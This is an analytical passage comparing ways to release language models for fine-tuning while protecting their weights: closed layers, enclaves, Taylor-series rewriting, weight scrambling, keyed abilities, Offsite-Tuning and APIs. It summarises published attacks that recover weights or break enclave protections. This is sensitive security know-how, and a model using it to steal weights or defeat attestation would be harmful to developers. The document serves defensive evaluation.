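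Some abilities disappeared sooner than others. With 1% of Llama2-7B closed, the replica solved none of GSM8K's school mathematics problems but still scored 52% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning where guessing gives 25%. A developer who wanted to protect only mathematical ability might therefore be able to close less of the model. However, an attacker who wanted to recover that ability would use data better suited to it than the standard attack set.

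Closing more than one layer brought no further benefit in this test, because closing one had already reduced recovery to its minimum. Closing more might still help against an attacker with a much larger budget, but Huang and colleagues did not test this. A cautious developer might want to close several layers as a safety margin, but the team's other results suggest that fine-tuning would then work less well for users. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B for mathematics with different numbers of bottom layers closed and tested it on GSM8K.

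| Bottom layers closed | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 29.3% |
| 1 | 29.0% |
| 5 | 21.8% |
| 9 | 21.5% |
| 13 | 20.9% |

The original model scored 20.2%, so closing five layers instead of one removed more than 80% of the benefit of fine-tuning. This loss is surprisingly large, given that users could still train 27 of the 32 layers. It may be partly due to the training settings, which Huang and colleagues do not report adjusting for each number of closed layers. On Phi-2, closing six layers instead of two lowered accuracy only from 59.6% to 58.6%, but fine-tuning had added less than two points.

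The experiments on Llama2-7B did not include versions with two, three or four closed layers, so a developer can't tell from the results whether closing one or two extra layers as a safety margin would reduce fine-tuning performance only slightly. To find out, the developer would have to fine-tune each of those versions on the tasks its customers care about and run larger attacks on them.

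## Where the closed layers run

A developer can run a closed layer on its own server or in a secure enclave on the user's premises. The choice determines who can read the user's text, how long a reply takes and how someone might steal the weights. Huang and colleagues' method picks bottom layers to close in both cases, although running a bottom layer on the developer's server is a poor choice for the user's privacy.

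### On the developer's server

Running the closed layers on the developer's server keeps their weights off the customer's premises. It also lets the developer count queries, which could expose a recovery attack that needs hundreds of thousands of them. However, it adds a delay to every token.

Suppose a round trip between the hospital and the server takes 50 milliseconds. A 500-token reply needs 500 of these trips, one after another:

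500 × 0.05 s = 25 s

More bandwidth would hardly help, because the messages are small. The hospital can send a token's vocabulary ID and get back 4,096 numbers, or about 8 KB. If its own computer needs another 20 milliseconds per token for layers 2 to 32, the reply takes 35 seconds instead of 10.

A doctor who reads the reply as it appears might not mind the delay. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 milliseconds per word, an average reading speed, as the standard a model should meet, and 70 milliseconds per token is well within it. The delay matters more when software has to wait for the whole reply. An assistant that generates 20 such replies to complete one task would wait more than eight minutes for network trips.

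Speculative decoding could reduce the number of trips. A small local model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If each trip produced four tokens on average, the network delay would fall from 25 seconds to about six.

The privacy problem has no comparable fix. The server still receives the user's text as vectors from the token table. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Split-and-Privatize Framework for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* that an attacker could recover up to 100% of a text from such vectors by looking up each one's nearest entry in the table.

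### Opening the bottom layers to protect the text

Shen and colleagues therefore reversed the split. The customer holds the bottom layers, runs its text through them, adds random noise to the hidden states and sends the result to the vendor, which runs the remaining layers and returns the output. During fine-tuning, the customer compares this output with the correct answers, which it keeps private, and sends back an error signal that the vendor uses to adjust its part of the model.

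The framework was tested on RoBERTa-Large, a 24-layer model with 355 million weights, which was fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The simulated attacker saw everything the vendor would see and also knew the original weights of the customer's layers. Ordinary fine-tuning, with the whole model in one place, reached 95.9% accuracy.

| Layers held by the customer | Tokens recovered, no noise | Accuracy, no noise | Tokens recovered, most noise | Accuracy, most noise |
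|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 95.8% | 76% | 92.0% |
| 4 | 62% | 95.7% | 58% | 91.9% |
| 6 | 41% | 95.5% | 30% | 86.1% |
| 8 | 23% | 95.2% | 15% | 83.9% |

Most of the protection came from the number of layers. Shen and colleagues recommend six layers with moderate noise, which made the attack fail on 62% of tokens and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Six layers without noise already made it fail on 59%. With the recommended setting, the attacker still recovered 38% of the tokens, which in a discharge letter could include a name or a diagnosis.

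Retraining the customer's part can worsen the leak. In one experiment, the customer held only the token table and trained it along with the rest of the model, so the vendor saw a slightly different version of each text in every round. At one noise level, this raised the share of recovered tokens from 64% to 92%.

Newer attacks also reach deeper layers. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports recovering prompts of up to 4,112 tokens from the hidden states of large language models. Even with enough noise to damage the model's answers significantly, the recovered text was still close in meaning to the original. The percentages in the table are the success rates of one 2023 attack on a small model, so a hospital could not treat them as an upper limit. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks and defences for models split in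 this way.

Text generation would cause another leak that a classification test can't reveal. The vendor's layers would compute the probabilities for each new token, so the vendor could follow most of the reply even if it couldn't read the prompt. Each token would also need a round trip again.

A vendor that runs the closed layers on a remote server has to choose between protecting the model and protecting users' text. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, closing the bottom layers resists recovery attacks best, but it exposes the text completely. Opening the bottom layers hides some of the text, but the vendor then keeps most of the model closed, which leaves users few layers to train.

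### How an enclave hides a layer

Running the closed layers in an enclave at the hospital avoids this choice because the text never leaves the building, but it also puts the closed weights there.

The processor hides them from the hospital by encrypting the enclave's memory with a key that the operating system and the machine's administrators never get. The developer also needs proof that the enclave is real before it sends any weights. The process that provides this proof is called attestation. For layer 1 of the hospital's model, it could work as follows:

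1. The hospital's server loads the developer's program into an enclave. The processor computes a measurement of the program, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the code.
2. The processor signs the measurement with a secret key. A chain of certificates links that key to the manufacturer.
3. The developer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
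4. If both are right, the developer sends the key that decrypts layer 1 over a connection that ends inside the enclave.
5. The program decrypts the weights and uses them. It can also seal them, which means storing them on disk in a form that only the same program on the same processor can open.

Enclaves differ in how much software they enclose. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while its TDX protects a whole virtual machine, including the operating system. Chrapek and colleagues found TDX much easier to use, but the developer has to trust far more code. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's equivalent of TDX, points out that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, but not that the code is correct. A bug in the developer's program could still leak layer 1.

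According to the same introduction, server enclaves mainly serve customers who rent machines from a cloud company. The design treats the company's software as hostile but trusts the company to guard the hardware against tampering. That assumption fits the hospital badly, because in an on-premises release the party guarding the hardware is the one the developer wants to keep out.

An enclave does not prevent a SEM attack, because the output of layer 1 still has to leave it.

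### Why designers closed only a few layers

Early enclaves were too small for a language model. The first processors with SGX set aside 128 MB of protected memory. At 16 bits per weight, one layer of Llama2-7B takes about 400 MB and the whole model about 14 GB. The enclave could not use a graphics processor (GPU) securely either, so everything inside it ran on the much slower main processor. Because of such limits, DarkneTZ put only a network's last layers in an enclave, even though an attacker can recover most of a model protected this way.

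In the position-paper version of their work, Huang and colleagues argue for partial protection partly because they consider enclosing a whole model prohibitively expensive. Closing a single layer adds little overhead. A current server processor can read 400 MB from memory in one or two milliseconds, so running layer 1 in an on-site enclave should add far less delay than a 50-millisecond network trip.

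But enclaves have grown. Intel's and AMD's current server processors can protect hundreds of gigabytes of memory, and Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since the H100 have a confidential mode that extends the protected area to the GPU. Researchers can now run an entire model inside an enclave and measure the overhead.

### What it costs to enclose the whole model

Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights entirely inside Intel enclaves, without a GPU, and ran further tests on an H100 GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested two newer models on the same type of GPU. Asad and Grunseid used the newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Each figure below is the slowdown relative to similar hardware with the protection off.

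| Hardware and task | Slowdown | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Intel processors, Llama 2 | Under 10% in throughput, under 20% in delay | Chrapek and colleagues |
| H100, text generation | 4–8% in throughput | Chrapek and colleagues |
| H100, Mistral-7B | About 21% in delay | *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* |
| H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | About 27–30% in delay | *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* |
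| B200, well-configured software | About 1–3% in throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200, standard software | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

As an exception to the first row, TDX slowed a model by 12% to 24% when Chrapek and colleagues spread it across two processors in one machine. The 70B model needed both processors and no longer met the 200-millisecond standard, so a hospital would want a GPU for a model of that size.

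The wide range for GPUs seems to depend largely on software. Asad and Grunseid traced much of the slowdown to the commands that the main processor sends to the GPU, which travel over an encrypted channel in confidential mode. Each command took about 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test that imitated a language model, generating one token required 181 commands and took 2.4 times as long as without protection. Bundling the commands and sending them together reduced the slowdown to 4%. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the slowdown on an H200 also shrank as the system processed more requests together and as prompts became longer.

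Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in showing small slowdowns, and they measured speed without testing whether the protection holds. Even so, the largest slowdown in the table is about a third, which is far from prohibitive. The performance argument for closing only a few layers is now weak for anyone who can buy recent data-centre GPUs. It still applies to customers with ordinary GPUs, which can run layers 2 to 32 but have no confidential mode.

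Enclosing everything also protects better against copying, because an attacker gets neither 31 finished layers nor any hidden states and has to work from the model's answers alone.

The remaining argument for partial protection is customisation. A developer could include a training program in the enclosure, so that the hospital could fine-tune every layer without sending its letters anywhere. But this would limit training methods as a fine-tuning API does, and the hospital's researchers could not examine or compress the weights. A semi-open model lets them choose their training methods and examine or compress the weights above layer 1.

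### Physical attacks on enclaves

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken server enclaves with cheap devices that sit between the processor and its memory:

- **Battering RAM (2025).** Researchers at KU Leuven extracted sensitive data from protected servers with a module that cost less than 50 euros. The attack works on the older DDR4 type of memory.
- **TEE.fail (2025).** This attack works on the newer DDR5 memory, with equipment that costs under $1,000 according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations on fully updated machines. They used such keys to defeat Nvidia's confidential mode as well, because it relies on the main processor's attestation.
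- **DDRop (2026).** De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a small board that an attacker can install in minutes on a DDR5 server. It interfered with protected virtual machines from both manufacturers, and on Intel TDX it also allowed the attacker to forge attestations.

A forged attestation would defeat the protection of a semi-open release. The developer would see a valid signature, send the key for layer 1 and unknowingly give the weights to an unprotected machine. The thief would then have the exact layer and wouldn't need a recovery attack, however carefully the developer had chosen which layer to close. A fully enclosed model would be equally vulnerable, because in either case one successful theft would give the thief a complete copy.

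Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of their enclaves' protections. SecurityWeek reported that both companies published advisories about TEE.fail, but SC Media found that neither intended to release mitigations. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that they gave the same reply about DDRop and that a simple software patch is not feasible.

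The weakness comes partly from making enclaves larger. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to encryption that always produces the same output for the same data at the same memory address, and concludes that a fix requires new hardware. The older SGX for consumer processors varied the encryption with every write and resisted this class of attack. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, current systems also do not check that the data in memory is up to date, because they are built to handle large cloud workloads. The small enclaves that could hold only part of a model were therefore better protected against a hostile owner than the large ones that can hold all of it.

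AMD's system has also had flaws that an attacker can exploit through software alone. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack from ETH Zurich that gave whoever controlled the host machine full access to protected memory and succeeded 100% of the time. AMD released firmware updates for it. XCA's *Mior* (September 2026), from the same project as Fabricked, reports another software-only attack that could read protected memory and forge attestations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting, also through software alone, the secret from which an older generation of AMD server processors derives its attestation keys. A hospital controls its own host machine, so its staff would already have the access these attacks require.

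The risk of tampering depends on the customer. A hospital with a contract and a reputation to protect is unlikely to tamper with its servers, although an employee might. A developer that sells to anyone who pays should expect some buyers to try tampering, since the equipment costs almost nothing compared with training a model.

As a compromise, the closed layers could run in a third company's data centre, where neither the hospital nor the developer could open the server. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded locations are harder to attack physically. The hospital's text would leave its premises, though only in encrypted form. This would not suit organisations whose rules require everything to stay on site.

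### Reading weights from power use

Another kind of physical attack measures a chip's power consumption while it computes. Power consumption varies slightly with the numbers the chip processes, so recordings of it, known as traces, contain some information about the weights. Encrypting the memory does not prevent this, because the processor has to decrypt the weights to use them.

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, studied how well such an attack could work on complete image networks. They simulated the recordings without measurement noise, which gave the attacker an unrealistically clear signal, and assumed that the attacker knew the network's architecture.

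| Network | Layers | Recordings needed for a copy as accurate as the original |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

The attack on ResNet-18 failed even with 200,000 recordings and more than $5,000 worth of computing. The attacker had to work upwards from the input, using the weights recovered so far to calculate the next layer's input. The number of recordings needed grew roughly exponentially with depth. In VGG-11, recovering the second layer took 500, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000.

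The first layers were the easiest to recover, and they were useful even when the rest of the attack failed. Qaiss and colleagues kept the recovered layers, replaced the others with random weights and trained the network on labelled images. The more layers they recovered, the fewer images they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original network's accuracy.

This is a problem for a design that closes only layer 1. The attacker in the study still had to retrain every layer above the recovered ones, but the developer of a semi-open model has already published those layers. A partly correct layer 1 might also be a much better starting point for a recovery attack than the random weights in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Closing a deeper layer instead would remove only part of the problem, because an attacker with all the layers below it could calculate its inputs exactly.

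There are good reasons to doubt that the attack would work on a large language model. With a realistic amount of noise and 12.24 million recordings, Qaiss and colleagues exactly recovered only 33.9% of the weights in the first layer of another image network. In the second layer, they recovered 1.7%. That first layer had 864 weights, whereas layer 1 of Llama2-7B has about 200 million. Rounding also makes weights harder to recover when a network adds up thousands of products, as Llama2-7B does for every number in its attention layers, because a slightly wrong weight often leaves the rounded total unchanged.

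Qaiss and colleagues consider their techniques unlikely to scale to modern language models, partly because such models have many layers. Having many layers would not protect a model with only one left to recover, but the problems of noise and size remain. Attacks on memory are the more immediate danger to the hospital's server, since they have already worked on real machines and do not get harder as the layer gets larger.

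## Other ways to release a model for fine-tuning while protecting its weights

A semi-open release withholds a few layers from the user. Other designs give the user a substitute for the full set of weights, which may be mathematically altered, scrambled, partly locked, or compressed. A fine-tuning API gives the user no weights. Several of these alternatives have failed, mostly because the altered weights still contained enough information to reconstruct the originals.

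### Weights rewritten as a series

*Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) proposed TaylorMLP as a kind of trial version. Users run the model slowly on their own machines, with their own data, and apply to the developer for the original weights if they want normal speed.

The method alters the feed-forward block in each layer. This block computes a list of numbers z, applies a fixed curve called an activation function to each of them, and multiplies the result by a matrix W. One output number is

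y_i = Σ_j W_ij · Act(z_j + b_j) + c_i

where b and c are learned constants. A Taylor series approximates a curve near a chosen point by adding up powers of the distance from that point. TaylorMLP picks a point p_j for each z_j and releases the coefficients

Θ_ijn = W_ij · Act⁽ⁿ⁾(p_j + b_j) / n!

for n from 0 to N, where Act⁽ⁿ⁾ is the n-th derivative of the curve. The constant c_i goes into the first term. The user's computer adds up Θ_ijn · (z_j − p_j)ⁿ over all j and n, which gives almost the same y_i without W, b or c.

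With N = 4, Llama-3-8B kept its average score of 44.0% on four benchmarks but took 4.3 times as long per token. Mistral-7B needed N = 8 and took 8.7 times as long. TaylorMLP also makes the files larger because it replaces each hidden weight with several numbers. When N is 4 it uses five, so the 1.31 billion hidden weights in Llama-3-8B become about 6.6 billion numbers.

For SiLU, the activation function in Llama and Mistral models, the series converges only within a limited distance of the chosen point. The approximation therefore doesn't become exact for every input as N grows, although Wang and colleagues state that it does. The benchmark scores suggest that this seldom mattered in practice.

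The design is meant to prevent fine-tuning with LoRA, on the grounds that LoRA needs the original weights. But it leaves the attention weights and the first feed-forward matrix unchanged, and gradients can pass through a sum of powers, so a user could probably attach LoRA to those parts. The experiments did not test this.

To test security, Wang and colleagues replaced the hidden weights with random numbers and retrained them. Mistral-7B's average score fell from 46.1% to 7.8%. In a second test, they trained the replacements on the original model's output probabilities, and the resulting model still predicted text very badly. Neither attack used the released coefficients, although this attacker, unlike an API customer, has them.

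Yang, Tang and colleagues did use them in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025). In six models with up to 13 billion parameters, they recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the hidden weights to within 1% of their true values. Recovering the largest model's weights took less than ten minutes on a machine without a GPU and cost $0.22.

TaylorMLP publishes several numbers for each hidden weight, and a public formula connects them. Raising N, the order of the Taylor series, slows honest users further and gives an attacker more numbers to use in recovering the weights. A developer could not repair a model it had already released this way.

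### Defining a secure release

Wang and colleagues had argued that recovery was infeasible without defining what an attacker would have to achieve. Yang and colleagues supply three definitions in the form of games, the usual method in cryptography:

- In the weight recovery game, the attacker receives the released files and tries to produce the original weights, within a small tolerance.
- In the efficient inference game, the attacker also receives an input and tries to produce the right output with less computation than the released version needs.
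- In the weight indistinguishability game, the attacker receives two different sets of weights trained on the same data, along with a release made from one of them, and tries to tell which one it was.

A scheme is secure in the first two games if every efficient attacker has a negligible chance of winning. In the third game, a random guess is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is defined as 2|P − ½|, where P is the probability that the attacker answers correctly. The scheme is secure in this game if that advantage is negligible for every efficient attacker.

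Preventing weight recovery is the weakest of the three guarantees. Anyone who can recover the weights can also compare them with the two candidates, so a scheme that fails the first game fails the third. Yang and colleagues argue that it also fails the second, since the attacker can run the recovered model. Their proof assumes that recovering the weights and running the model once takes less time than running the released version once. This assumption doesn't hold for TaylorMLP on short inputs. Recovery took 319 seconds for Llama2-7B, while TaylorMLP with N = 8 adds about 0.3 seconds per token to a model of similar size, so the attack saves time only after roughly a thousand tokens. An attacker can easily run that many in practice, but a better definition would let the attacker spread the recovery time over many inputs.

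These definitions fit a semi-open model poorly. Layers 2 to 32 of the hospital's model are public, so an attacker could win the indistinguishability game every time by comparing them with the two candidates. An attacker who trained a substitute for layer 1 that worked perfectly but had different weights would still lose the recovery game. A developer who wants to stop attackers from making a working copy therefore learns little from either outcome.

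Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, count an attack as successful if the copy's accuracy comes within a set margin of the victim's, which they set at five percentage points. The attacker sees a limited number of versions of the protected weights and has a limited number of labelled examples. This criterion is similar to the recovery ratio, but it covers every efficient attacker instead of three particular training methods. It doesn't subtract what the attacker could have achieved without the release, so under this definition no scheme can protect a victim that is only four points more accurate than a free model.

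### Scrambled weights and a small enclave

The best-known way to use a small enclave without giving up whole layers is to put scrambled weights on the ordinary GPU and keep what is needed to unscramble them in the enclave. *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) scrambles the weights by changing their order.

Suppose part of a layer multiplies a hidden state (x₁, x₂, x₃) by the weights (5, −1, 2), which gives 5x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃. If the developer stores the weights as (2, 5, −1), the result is correct only if the hidden state is reordered to (x₃, x₁, x₂). TransLinkGuard reorders the weights in every layer, and the enclave puts each hidden state into the matching order. A hidden state with 4,096 numbers has too many possible orders for an attacker to try them all.

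An attacker could compare what goes into the enclave with what comes out, so the enclave adds random noise to data before sending it to the GPU and removes the noise's effect afterwards. For Llama2-7B, the enclave does about 0.01% of the arithmetic. Li and colleagues counted operations but did not measure the delay from passing data between the GPU and the enclave in every layer, which may be the larger overhead.

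The user gets a model that the developer has already fine-tuned for the user's task. The design doesn't include a way for users to train it themselves.

In tests on five models, Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who had less than 1% of the task's training data. Copies made from the scrambled weights were on average 1.01 times as accurate as copies made without any of the victim's weights, compared with 2.50 times for copies made from unprotected weights.

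The same experiments included two versions of Llama2-7B with whole layers hidden. One hid the first layer, as SOLID does, and the other hid the last layer and everything after it. The figures are the copies' accuracy in percent.

| Task | Nothing hidden | First layer hidden | Last layer and final step hidden | TransLinkGuard | Everything hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 42.7 | 15.9 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
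| Spider (code) | 35.8 | 8.9 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 71.0 | 13.5 | 17.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 68.3 | 45.0 | 26.3 | 6.9 | 4.5 |

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Huang and colleagues. With the first layer hidden, the copy kept 66% of the victim's accuracy on SQuAD and 37% on GSM8K, whereas Huang and colleagues' replicas of Llama2-7B solved almost no mathematics problems. Hiding the end of the model also protected it better than hiding the beginning on three of the four tasks.

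Differences between the two sets of experiments could explain this. Li and colleagues' attacker trained on the task itself instead of general material, and their version of the last layer included the final step, which Huang and colleagues left open. Li and colleagues also don't state what values the missing layer started from. If they took them from the public Llama2-7B, the attacker started with values close to those of the hidden layer, which would make the attack much easier. Even so, their result is the most direct evidence from another group that an attacker may be able to recover a useful copy of Llama2-7B when layer 1 is closed, at least for a single task.

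### How the scrambling failed

TransLinkGuard must use fresh noise every time, because an attacker who sees the same noise twice can start to cancel it. Removing the noise's effect requires multiplying the noise by the layer's weights, which takes as much computation as the multiplication the enclave was meant to avoid. Li and colleagues suggest computing these products in advance. For Llama2-7B, storing them would take about 260 KB per token, or 130 MB for a 500-token reply.

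*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack on a system that resembles TransLinkGuard and reuses a fixed set of noise vectors. The attack recovered the secret order in every layer and with it all the model's weights.

Reordering has a more basic weakness when the developer has fine-tuned a public model. Each column of a weight matrix is a vector. Reordering and scaling the columns doesn't change the directions of these vectors, and fine-tuning often changes them only slightly. An attacker can therefore match the scrambled columns to those of the public model. Zhang and colleagues used a similar comparison in 2023 to undo the scrambling in ShadowNet, an earlier system for image networks.

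In 2025, *Game of Arrows* demonstrated the problem in five published schemes and proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, which changes the direction of each column of a weight matrix by adding a multiple of one secret vector. About a year later, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found that ArrowCloak's shared vector leaves a pattern across the whole matrix. Its attack matched between 99.92% and 100% of the columns in six combinations of model and task, without querying the victim model. The copies of three classifiers agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. None of the six combinations used a large language model, although one of the classifiers used GPT-2.

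ArrowCloak could add more secret arrows, but the enclave would have to do more work to remove them. Liu and colleagues tried up to 512 on BERT-base, whose hidden states have 768 numbers. The copy then agreed with the original only 48% of the time on a two-class task, so the protection worked in that test. But for a 768-by-768 matrix, removing 512 arrows takes about a third more arithmetic than the original multiplication, so the developer might as well run the whole layer in the enclave.

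*Game of Arrows* also argued that breaking ArrowCloak would be as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem about noisy equations on which much modern cryptography rests. Liu and colleagues point out that the argument runs in the wrong direction. A proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. The paper instead rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to look like that problem, which does not show that ArrowCloak is hard to break, because easy problems can also be written in the form of hard ones.

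Zhou and colleagues explain why new versions keep running into trouble. Adding a completely random matrix R to the weights would hide them very well, but the enclave would then have to subtract the effect of R, which takes as much work as the original layer. Practical schemes therefore use operations that are cheap to undo. Zhou and colleagues show that the weight changes in seven of them, including TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak, are all special cases of

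(W + S + L) D Π

Here S changes a small fraction of the weights, L adds a few shared vectors, D scales the columns and Π reorders them. A designer gains nothing by applying more of these operations, because the result still fits the formula. Two reorderings in a row are equivalent to one, and the same is true of the other operations.

Their attack produced accurate copies even against the general formula. Some systems regularly change the scrambling so that an attacker can't study one version for long, but this helps the attack, which combines several scrambled versions of the same weights. Zhou and colleagues then added two operations that mix columns and rows. On four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, this made the copies, on average, no better than those of an attacker who sees no weights. They tested the extended scheme only against their existing attack, which they did not adapt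 to the new operations, and they do not claim that the scheme is secure in general.

*Amulet* (2025) makes a stronger claim. Its theorems state that the scrambled weights and intermediate results carry no information about the original weights. If the proofs are correct, a better algorithm or a faster computer would not help an attacker who studies the scrambled material. Even then, an attacker could train a copy on the model's answers, which depend on the weights. ArrowCloak's history is a reason to wait for outside checks of the proofs.

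Liu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues all assumed that the attacker had the public model the victim was derived from. If a developer trained its model from scratch and never released a related one, the model would be harder to attack this way. The same is true of models protected by closed layers. Every scheme in this family also depends on the enclave staying secure, because a customer who breaks into it gets the secret orders and can unscramble everything.

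### A key for extra abilities

El Feghali and Patel protect particular abilities instead of the whole model. Their Tiered Language Models work normally for everyone, and a secret key unlocks the protected abilities in the same weights.

The key is a list of swaps. It exchanges attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention within a layer, between different layers, and does the same with individual units of the feed-forward blocks. The swaps affect about 5% of the parameters. Swapping parts of a finished model would wreck it, so the developer has to prepare for the key from the start:

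1. During initial training, the model learns from public text both with and without the swaps. The swappable 5% learns only from the swapped arrangement, which teaches the public version to rely on the other 95%.
2. The developer then trains only the swappable part on private data, in the swapped arrangement. A penalty keeps the public version's predictions close to what they were.

Preparing the model by training the swapped arrangement at every twentieth step adds about 5% to the computation. The public version of the smaller model needed about 6% more training steps to match an ordinary model. The key for a model with 650 million parameters takes up about 13 KB.

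El Feghali and Patel trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. The larger model learned Spanish with the key, while its public version showed no improvement. The smaller one memorised 400 invented biographies perfectly with the key and recalled none without it. In a test of following instructions, the keyed version's win rate rose from about 50% to over 85%, and the public version's fell to about 15%. These add up to about 100%, so the judge probably compared the two versions with each other. That would show that the keyed version did much better than the public one, but not how good it was. The method also worked with three keys in a hierarchy, which unlocked German, then Turkish, then Spanish.

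The attack tests all used the invented biographies. An attacker who fine-tuned the public version on half of them recalled none of the other half, and did no better than someone who started from a model that had never seen any. But the biographies are unrelated, so learning some of them gives little help with the rest. Practicing a skill on a few examples does help with others, so a more informative test would fine-tune the public version on a little Spanish and see whether it learned faster than a model with no Spanish hidden in it.

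Accuracy also stayed near zero until the attacker knew more than 90% of the swaps in the key. But accuracy may not reflect early progress, as with replicas of semi-open models. If the loss on private text fell a little with each correct swap, an attacker could use it to find the key piece by piece. El Feghali and Patel acknowledge that they did not test structured searches for the key and that they have no cryptographic proof. They also found that the private training left traces that a simple detector could use to pick out the swappable parts, with an F1 score of 54% (a measure that combines how many it found with how often it was right). The detector did not reveal how to swap them.

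This design would give the hospital more freedom than a semi-open model. Its staff could train, compress and study every weight of the public version, and nobody could withdraw it. The developer gives up more, because the public version is a complete working model. The developer also has little control over the key once a customer has it, since anyone can copy a 13 KB file and the developer can't change which key works on weights it has already published.

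### Training against a compressed copy

In Offsite-Tuning, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2023, the developer keeps the model's middle layers private and sends the hospital a compressed copy of them, along with a few trainable layers called adapters. The hospital trains the adapters on its discharge letters, using the compressed copy in place of the real middle layers. It then returns the adapters, and the developer fits them into the full model.

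The letters stay in the hospital during training, although the adapters may retain some information from them. Afterwards, the finished model runs wherever the developer keeps the middle layers. If that is the developer's server, the hospital has to send its prompts there.

Adapters trained with a poor compressed copy may not suit the real layers, but if the copy is very good, the developer has given away a usable model. A very good copy would also give an attacker a much better starting point than random numbers for rebuilding the real middle layers. A semi-open model avoids the mismatch because users train with the real closed layer in place.

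Wang and colleagues object that Offsite-Tuning requires users to fine-tune, which is expensive and hard for people who are not machine-learning engineers. The objection is fair for someone who only wants to try a model, but it matters less to an organisation that wants to fine-tune anyway.

### Leaving the training to the developer

With a fine-tuning API, the developer keeps all the weights. Zhao and colleagues say such an API usually has two interfaces, one for training a custom model and one for getting predictions from it. Neither reveals the architecture or the parameters. The developer can watch the queries for signs of copying, as it could with a closed layer on its own server, and can also slightly alter the outputs.

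An attacker can use only the model's answers, as with a fully enclosed model. Those answers can be enough to copy its performance. Zhao and colleagues cite research that achieved performance similar to GPT-3.5's with minimal resources.

An API's drawbacks for users led to semi-open models. For an organisation that is allowed to share its data, an API is probably the safest choice for the developer and the least work for the user.

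### The designs compared

Researchers can test a scheme against a formal definition of security, but having a definition doesn't make the scheme secure. Yang and colleagues' definitions apply to any release of altered weights, and TaylorMLP doesn't satisfy them. Zhou and colleagues' definition covers scrambled weights, for which *Amulet* also offers theorems. El Feghali and Patel define precisely how a key rearranges a model, but not what an attacker must be unable to do. Huang and colleagues' condition for closing layers compares the results of a particular attack, so it is a test criterion rather than a security definition. None of these works defines security for Offsite-Tuning or fine-tuning APIs.

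| Design | Where the user's data goes | What the user can train | What stays secret | Strongest published attack result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed layers | To the developer's server, or nowhere with an enclave on site | The open layers | The closed layers | Copy of Llama2-7B with layer 1 hidden kept 66% of the victim's accuracy on SQuAD (Li and colleagues) |
| TaylorMLP | Nowhere | Nothing by design, perhaps the unaltered weights | The original feed-forward weights | At least 99.76% of hidden weights recovered for $0.22 or less (Yang and colleagues) |
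| Scrambled weights with an enclave | Nowhere | Nothing, in the published designs | The scrambling, held in the enclave | At least 99.92% of ArrowCloak's columns matched without queries (Liu and colleagues) |
| Tiered Language Models | Nowhere | Every weight of the public version | The key | Swappable parts partly identified, no private ability recovered (El Feghali and Patel) |
| Offsite-Tuning | Training data stays with the user, later prompts go to wherever the full model runs | The adapters | The real middle layers | Not tested in the studies above |
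| Fine-tuning API | To the developer | The developer's model, with the settings it offers | All weights | Final matrix of commercial models extracted, and copies trained on answers alone |
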